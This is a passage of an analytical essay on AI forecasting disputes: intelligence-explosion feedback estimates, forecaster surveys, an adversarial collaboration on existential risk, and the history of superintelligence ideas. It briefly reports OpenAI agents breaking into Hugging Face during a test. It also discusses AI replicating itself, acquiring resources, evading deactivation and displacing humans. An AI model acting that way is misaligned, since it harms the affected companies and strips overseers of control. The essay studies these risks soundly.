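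Suppose direct feedback is 0.4, and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the acceleration fades. If the same gain speeds up research by 1.4%, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so the acceleration sustains itself. This test is equivalent to asking whether the exponent in the growth equation is above 1, but it divides the question into parts that companies can measure separately. It also partly avoids Lewis's objection, because measuring capability on a different scale raises one of the two multiplied numbers and lowers the other to match, so their product stays the same.

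Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%. At 14 points a year, research productivity would have to rise about sevenfold annually, and it was rising a little more than threefold. On this estimate, AI has not yet reached the threshold, although the feedback from AI capability to AI research seems to be getting stronger.

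The 9% figure relies partly on how much help engineers say they get from AI, so it may be too high, but the calculation also predates METR's November findings. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could also fizzle out if research runs short of data, computing power for experiments, or people with good judgment. Or AI might become much better at optimising algorithms without improving equally at anything else. Performance on AI research benchmarks would then rise explosively while most of the economy carried on much as before, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

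### From activity to output

AI agents appear much less capable in records of real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Completion rates also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing some of the code that runs them. So agents at OpenAI probably complete about half of the tasks that would take a person around two hours, whereas on METR's tests they complete half of those that would take about a working week.

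Using the stricter standard of 80% success, Naam estimates task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that use Epoch's index to extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. The messiness of real work probably explains another part.

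Naam's 80% standard is also unusually sensitive to badly specified tasks. If 15% of the requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for this, though nobody knows the right adjustment. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, his comparison is good evidence against treating METR's horizons as the length of job a company can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

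The gap between work done and products finished is wider still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. To see how this can happen, suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can release about 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more.

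This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it counts against using the amount of code AI writes as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, which would start inside AI companies, where the output that matters is better AI. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI produces, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide their research budgets among people, data and computing power. With those figures, outsiders could tell whether AI was helping more each year and whether progress was speeding up by more than the extra spending would explain. If AI's share of the advances kept rising but progress didn't speed up, that would cast serious doubt on the explosion claim.

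## What evidence forecasters say would change their minds

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. It asked other researchers in the same survey the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The answers about danger were also inconsistent. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question covered only cases where this happened because people could not control AI, although an outcome with a specified cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause.

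In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a stricter definition: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because these dates assume such AI arrives by 2100, an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of it by 2050 at only 40%, half of the 80%.

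Surveys like these record what people believe but not what would change their minds. The institute had tried to find that out three years earlier by bringing together people who disagreed about the catastrophe claim and asking them to look for evidence that would change their views.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and agree in advance what would count as evidence. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

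Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers picked these sceptics from the 2022 tournament because they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them. Since the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, the results don't measure how common either view is.

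The study defined "existential catastrophe" strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

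The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170. The discussions explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell slightly, even though their median rose.

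In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said that nobody had, and about 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify as either.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

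- The groups did not understand each other, or had not argued for long enough.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters that go deeper than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

After the 2022 tournament, outsiders attributed the disagreement to misunderstanding. Scott Alexander, for example, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. The new study gives moderate evidence against this explanation. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics had argued that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned group listed much the same points for them. The sceptics could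 also explain why fast progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of alignment worried the concerned group.

Some misunderstanding may have remained, since listing an argument is easier than appreciating its strength. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people complained that the other side had misread them. But explaining the basic arguments again probably wouldn't have helped much.

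### How much an answer is worth

To test whether the groups had different expectations for the near future, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all close by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how they would then rate the risk of catastrophe. The organisers calculated the risk estimate that a "no" would imply.

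A useful crux has to have a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called value of information. In their example, a concerned participant starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant will move to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these have to average out to the present belief:

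0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This person can expect their forecast to move by about 7.5 percentage points in one direction or the other, though they can't expect to become more or less worried on average.

Percentage points are a poor measure for small risks, though, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use logarithms. If p is the present probability of catastrophe and q the later one, the information gained is

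D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.054 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The average is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. A crystal ball that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% of a crystal ball.

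For the median concerned participant, the best question on the list was worth 5.3% as much as certainty, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. Sceptics' low forecasts also limited the chance they could give to a large increase. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would push it above 1%, because that possibility alone would bring their average later forecast above 0.1%.

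These are the median answers to some of the questions. The starting medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics, and the figures in a row need not come from the same person:

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of this | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of this | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
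| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
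| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The concerned and sceptical groups both gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved, but they disagreed about whether a solution mattered. It would have removed most of the concerned group's worry without changing the median sceptic's view.

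Faster economic growth had no value of information for the median person in either group, nor did a law requiring tests before an AI system's release or four published demonstrations of AI models pursuing the instrumental goals that theorists predict. Several participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce. Both sides had largely discounted these results in advance, which is a problem for experimenters who hope to settle the dispute with one more striking laboratory result.

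The oddest result was in mathematics, where the sceptics thought AI twice as likely to solve a famous open problem as the concerned group did. The question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are the subject of a Millennium problem. If experts accept it as a solution and credit the AI with the key steps, the answer will be "yes" more than three years early. Hardly any of these sceptics would have to change their minds, though, because they doubted the catastrophe claim without doubting that AI would become very capable.

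### The best shared question

Forecasters can also judge a question by how much its answer would reduce a disagreement. Suppose Alice gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and nearly all their disagreement will disappear.

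Nobody in the study found such a question for the two groups. The best one was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and avoid deactivation while operating "in the wild". The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation. Each group had 11 people, and this was the most useful question available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

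Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, under invented names. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. This is how the answer would affect them:

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| The evaluator finds all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

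Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the study combines into 22%. The expected gap shrinks by about 5%, or 1.2 points, on the study's logarithmic measure, and by about one point when the two gaps are averaged directly.

The finding that people usually expect to convince sceptics would widen the gap between Yael's and Blake's forecasts, because Yael would react to it much more strongly. Their forecasts would move closer only if the finding didn't appear and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would have reacted more than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of appearing.

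Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One sceptic pointed out that a model might barely have the abilities and never harm anyone, and that the news would make people strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would have become less worried, since a positive result would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. As Duhem would have expected, the same observation counted for or against the catastrophe claim depending on what else a person believed.

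The events of 2026 came close to what the question describes but did not clearly settle it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and METR's report on the incident described how they had behaved and coordinated. That falls short of concluding that models can copy themselves, obtain resources and survive attempts to deactivate them. The incident better fits a looser question on the sceptics' list, which was whether developers would try to disable one of their own systems, built for at least $10 million, after it had shown "power-seeking behavior", a term that included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI moved to contain its agents, so a lenient judge might already answer "yes". The median sceptic had given that outcome a 5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%.

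The participants may not update as they said they would. When they forecast the effects of new AI policies, the concerned group mostly expected to change their minds very little. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Their answers could also depend on how long they thought. One question described two AI-caused disasters, the later one at least ten times as bad. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on the same question, the median answer was 17%, which meant the disasters would lower their estimate instead. The individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

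These conditional forecasts are still useful because they commit people to saying in advance how evidence would change their minds. But nobody knows how accurate they are, and Rosenberg and colleagues admit that with so few participants, many of the questions can't be reliably ranked. They also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Ten questions that would each close 5% of the gap would not necessarily close half of it together, because the outcomes are correlated. If AI evades shutdown, for example, it is also more likely to write better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because if one existed, people would already disagree less. The Alice and Bob example shows that this isn't strictly true, but two people who had found such a question would probably have argued about it until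 their forecasts moved closer together.

### 2045 or 2450

The groups' views of the distant future were closer than their headline forecasts. The organisers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. This standard is weaker than superintelligence, but the forecasts mean that the sceptics were not relying on AI progress stopping.

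They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long delay because the last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might also lag far behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. Finally, powerful AI might not be widely used, because people decide against it or find it too expensive. The sceptics put the probability of this at about 20%, and the concerned group at 4%.

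Participants also gave probabilities for a wider set of disasters, which included AI halving the world's population or making people's lives miserable, as well as extinction:

| When the disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians, which don't have to sum to the overall figure.) The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years. Even for the period before 2100, the sceptics gave the wider set of disasters more than 60 times the probability they gave to existential catastrophe. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

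The definition of catastrophe explains part of the dispute, but a large disagreement remains. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. The widest gap was over AI killing everyone intentionally, to which the concerned group gave 12% and the sceptics 0.02%. The groups were much closer on extinction through human misuse of AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about misuse causing a severe fall in human well-being, at 4% against 2%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI systems will develop aims that make killing people worthwhile. The sceptics thought such aims possible but saw no good reason to expect them over the many others an AI could have.

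Participants could not agree whether explosive economic growth would be evidence for or against the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest sceptical forecast was below the lowest concerned one, so such growth would be strong evidence about how well the sceptics understood AI's economic effects. But when the organisers asked what it would imply about the risk of catastrophe, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference, with both groups split. Growth like that would show that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had so far managed to control it.

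The concerned group thought human displacement more likely than not by 2045, so they will have been wrong if people are still in charge in 2060. The sceptics' date of 2450 could turn out to be wrong in any year before then, but nobody alive today will be able to confirm it.

### Whose mind would have to change?

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they didn't agree on which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, since the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group saw the extraordinary claim as being that humans would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent, and pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans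 arrived.

Both groups also distrusted long chains of events, and each thought the other's forecast depended on one. The sceptics listed everything that has to go wrong before humanity dies, multiplied the probabilities, and got a small number. A concerned participant called this "default-success" reasoning. The concerned group started from everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, and also got a small number. Forecasts for 2030 won't show which list to start from.

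For each group, the most informative question that closes by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects participants' trust in their peers' judgment than tribal loyalty. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would change yours too. But the groups trusted different people. One sceptic said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and hadn't convinced him already, so he saw little reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

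Asking whether experts will change their minds can widen the gap between forecasters' estimates. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

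Claire's forecast is also so low that evidence can hardly change it. To raise it from one in a billion to just 1%, an observation would have to be about ten million times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. For somebody who starts at 0.1%, the ratio need only be about 10. Very few people could honestly claim that any experiment on an AI model has a ratio of ten million, so a forecast like Claire's is much like the unfalsifiable claims that sceptics complain about. The same is true of forecasts very close to 100%.

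### A search for disagreement that failed

The 2023 participants were mostly anonymous, but two years later some of the best-known opponents in the debate tried something similar in public. In July 2025, CSET hosted a two-day workshop where the researcher Nicholas Carlini, "AI as Normal Technology" co-author Sayash Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* co-authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

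The statement relies on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until then, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. The shared forecasts for the time before it can already be compared with events:

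| Shared expectation | Date given | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | 2027 or 2028 | The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness had reached 62.7% |
| Automating parts of AI research speeds it up, "but not dramatically so" | Until strong AGI | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before |
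| AI mostly serves as a tool and can't work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Agents finished about half of week-long tasks on METR's tests, but only about half of two-hour tasks at OpenAI |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models |

The forecast about benchmarks has been accurate so far. The two about research speed and independent work are hard to judge because the statement doesn't define dramatic acceleration or a long period. Both sides were wrong about research speed if a factor of 1.9 counts as dramatic, but right if the word means a factor of ten.

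The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are the most serious challenge to the shared expectation. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A proof that passes the check shows only that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from its assumptions, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal version matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and worth having. Whether this counts as independent discovery also depends on how much people contributed, such as by choosing the problems, and on whether one regards mathematics as science. If much of the work survives this scrutiny, the shared expectation will have been too cautious by more than two years.

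A run of mathematical discoveries by AI would contradict both sides' forecasts, so it would only partly help to decide between them. It would probably favour *AI 2027* somewhat, since that forecast gave faster progress a better chance. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress depends on feedback from the real world, and a computer can check a proof without any. They would find it much harder to explain a comparable run of discoveries in medicine or chemistry, where somebody has to carry out experiments.

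People who agree on a statement can also assign very different probabilities to it. Everyone who signed the statement thinks strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Suppose the *AI 2027* team gives arrival before 2029 a 40% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 2%. If strong AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 in favour of the *AI 2027* team. If it doesn't, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor. Three more years without strong AGI should therefore move an undecided observer only slightly towards Narayanan and Kapoor.

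The two sides also agreed on a surprising amount of policy. Both regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think nobody should currently give AI control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. A government could therefore act on several of the main recommendations without first deciding which side is right about the next decade.

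Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if people develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years. They also wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement, so METR's measurements at Anthropic are relevant to both them and their opponents. The *AI 2027* forecasters made a softer commitment. They think AI will probably stop failing at simple everyday jobs, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website, within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. If an AI assistant still sometimes books flights to the wrong city in 2035, that would be quite good evidence against the *AI 2027* forecasters, because most of their larger predictions require AI to be far more reliable than that.

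Waiting until 2035 does little to help people who have to make decisions now, and the authors said they were still working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner. A reader commenting on the Asterisk statement suggested testing whether AI can learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples or needs 10,000. This is a better test than another benchmark score because Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting slow progress is much weaker if AI can learn a new job from ten real attempts.

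## Why the idea keeps returning in intellectual communities

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters are continuing an argument that began before computers existed. Since 1863, people have repeatedly warned that machines will surpass their makers, and critics have often answered that such warnings come from religious longing, cleverness or money. To judge that answer, we need to know why the idea keeps returning and whether it would do so even if it were false.

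### From Butler to Good

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 arguing that machines, bred by humans, were evolving much faster than animals. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and proposed, perhaps half in jest, a "war to the death" against the machines. No machine of his day could think, so his inspiration was Darwin's new theory of evolution, published four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*.

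Alan Turing applied the idea to real computers in a 1951 talk in Manchester. He said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines improve, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". He credited Butler with foreseeing this catastrophe, but Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* leaves out those words when it quotes the sentence. Wiener also worried that a machine could do great harm by pursuing the exact purpose people had given it. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation the same year. In 1965 I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion.

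### From mailing lists to governments

Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake us, and in 1993 he predicted a date by which it would happen. A community also formed around the idea in the 1990s. The extropians were libertarian futurists who met on an internet mailing list and hoped that technology would abolish disease and death. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that they wanted people to build superintelligence for this purpose. Nick Bostrom joined their discussions in 1996, as a graduate student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson also took part. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, and later turned to preventing a catastrophe. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence today therefore began as enthusiasts.

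In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the explosion claim on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and sell to one another, so no project would get that far ahead. Neither doubted that superintelligence was possible, and such a detailed dispute among people who took the idea seriously was new. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong the following year. The dispute over *AI 2027* is still about much the same question as the 2008 debate.

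Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a large audience in 2014. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas, and that the book was not meant to be deeply original. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and Stephen Hawking echoed its warning.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument had hardly changed since Bostrom's book, but many of the people now making it had built the technology.

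In the wave of 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* added dates and numbers, and by the summer of 2026 people who accepted the catastrophe claim could cite real events as evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still relied mainly on the older theoretical argument.

These episodes are connected, so they should not count as separate discoveries. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, Vinge cited Good, and Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky knew one another's ideas from the same mailing list. Eight people reaching the same conclusion independently would be some evidence for it, but agreement among people who influenced one another is much weaker evidence.

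Histories of the idea can also make its descent from earlier thinkers look too neat. In the essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), O'Sullivan says that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of machines that would improve their own design. O'Sullivan's source is a 1958 recollection by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology in general and a "singularity" after which human life could not continue as we know it, but he did not mention self-improving machines.

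### A new religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the present world is painful and limited, a transformation is near, and afterwards people will live in perfected bodies in a better world. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to get those bodies by copying their minds into machines.

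The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied religious hopes and fears about AI. One of her examples is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet.

Critics often make the comparison more bluntly. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion". Ten years later, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) included the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" A page from the Social Science Research Council distinguishes millennialism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, from millenarianism, in which the better age usually arrives through catastrophe.

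These resemblances are real. The extropians did hope to live forever, and a friend from Bostrom's student days attributed Bostrom's interest in science to the same desire. But nearly any forecast of sudden upheaval resembles a prophecy of the apocalypse, including accurate warnings about nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect no salvation if companies carry on as they are, which would be unusual for a religion. Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency for people to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

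The religious explanation can also be too flexible. In LessWrong's own 2023 survey, about two thirds of the 558 respondents were atheists. A critic can say that they have replaced God with an AI, but if they had been devout, the critic could equally have said that they were extending their faith to machines. So the members' religion doesn't support the theory unless critics predict beforehand what it should be. The theory also doesn't explain when the idea returns, because people fear death in every decade.

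### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, offered a psychological explanation in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016). He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the "inside view" and consider their arguments, you may be completely persuaded after an hour. On the "outside view", you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you shut the door.

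Cegłowski uses both views against the case for AI risk. From the inside, he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, that an AI would want to improve itself, and that cleverness gives much power over others. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. From the outside, he sees grandiosity, a promise of immortality, requests for money, and wealthy men who think they are Batman. He thinks people who reach preposterous conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning, and feel sure of them, are "the wrong people to be running a culture".

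His best point comes from an essay by Scott Alexander, who used to read alternative histories by cranks and find each one convincing, even though they contradicted one another. If you find five incompatible histories equally persuasive, at most one is right, so your sense of being persuaded is correct at most a fifth of the time. It is then reasonable to stop trusting that sense about history, even when you can't find the flaw in an argument.

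The same rule applies to persuasive essays against superintelligence, and Cegłowski's talk is one of the most persuasive. The outside view also depends on which group you compare people with. People who worry about superintelligence may look like a cult if you compare them with the visitors in robes, but you could also compare them with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski opens his talk with those physicists and calls their concern legitimate. They too were clever people considering the end of the world through abstract calculation, but as he says, they had well-understood laws to calculate with, which is an inside-view reason for trusting them. In its January 2017 reply, MIRI answered his inside-view arguments one by one before discussing how people should conduct such debates.

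Many of the idea's supporters are clever. We would expect this if clever people were unusually vulnerable to the idea, but also if the idea were true and hard to understand. Many of its opponents are just as clever. So cleverness helps explain who hears the argument first, but it is weak evidence of whether the argument is any good.

### Forums, careers and prizes

A community can keep an idea alive when few people outside it are interested. Political scientists call such a group an "epistemic community". *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. In their 2024 study of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, for a community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge.

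They studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Together these can draw a person deeply into the subject. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a club that reads Bostrom's book, finds forums about the future of AI, and decides to work on reducing the danger. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research from the same forums. Forecasts give such people reason to think the problem is urgent, and prizes pay them to think about it.

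According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues worry mainly about heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a small group's great influence on policy, and everyone coming to think alike. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed also argued that stories about AI affect which research governments fund and how journalists write about it.

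This is a good account of how the idea survived between 1996 and 2014, when few outsiders cared. But physicists and climate scientists also have conferences, mentors, prizes and shared jargon. Ahmed and colleagues describe how people in AI safety come to share beliefs, but they would need to compare the field with others to show that AI safety's practices are worse at correcting mistakes.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised large sums to these causes, went bankrupt in November 2022. The community survived, so it didn't depend on that one source of money. But other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so it is hard to tell what kept people interested.

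### Promises and money

Sociologists who study expectations about technology have found that a bold promise can change events before anybody knows whether it is true. The promise attracts money and allies, researchers then have to meet the targets they announced, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind.

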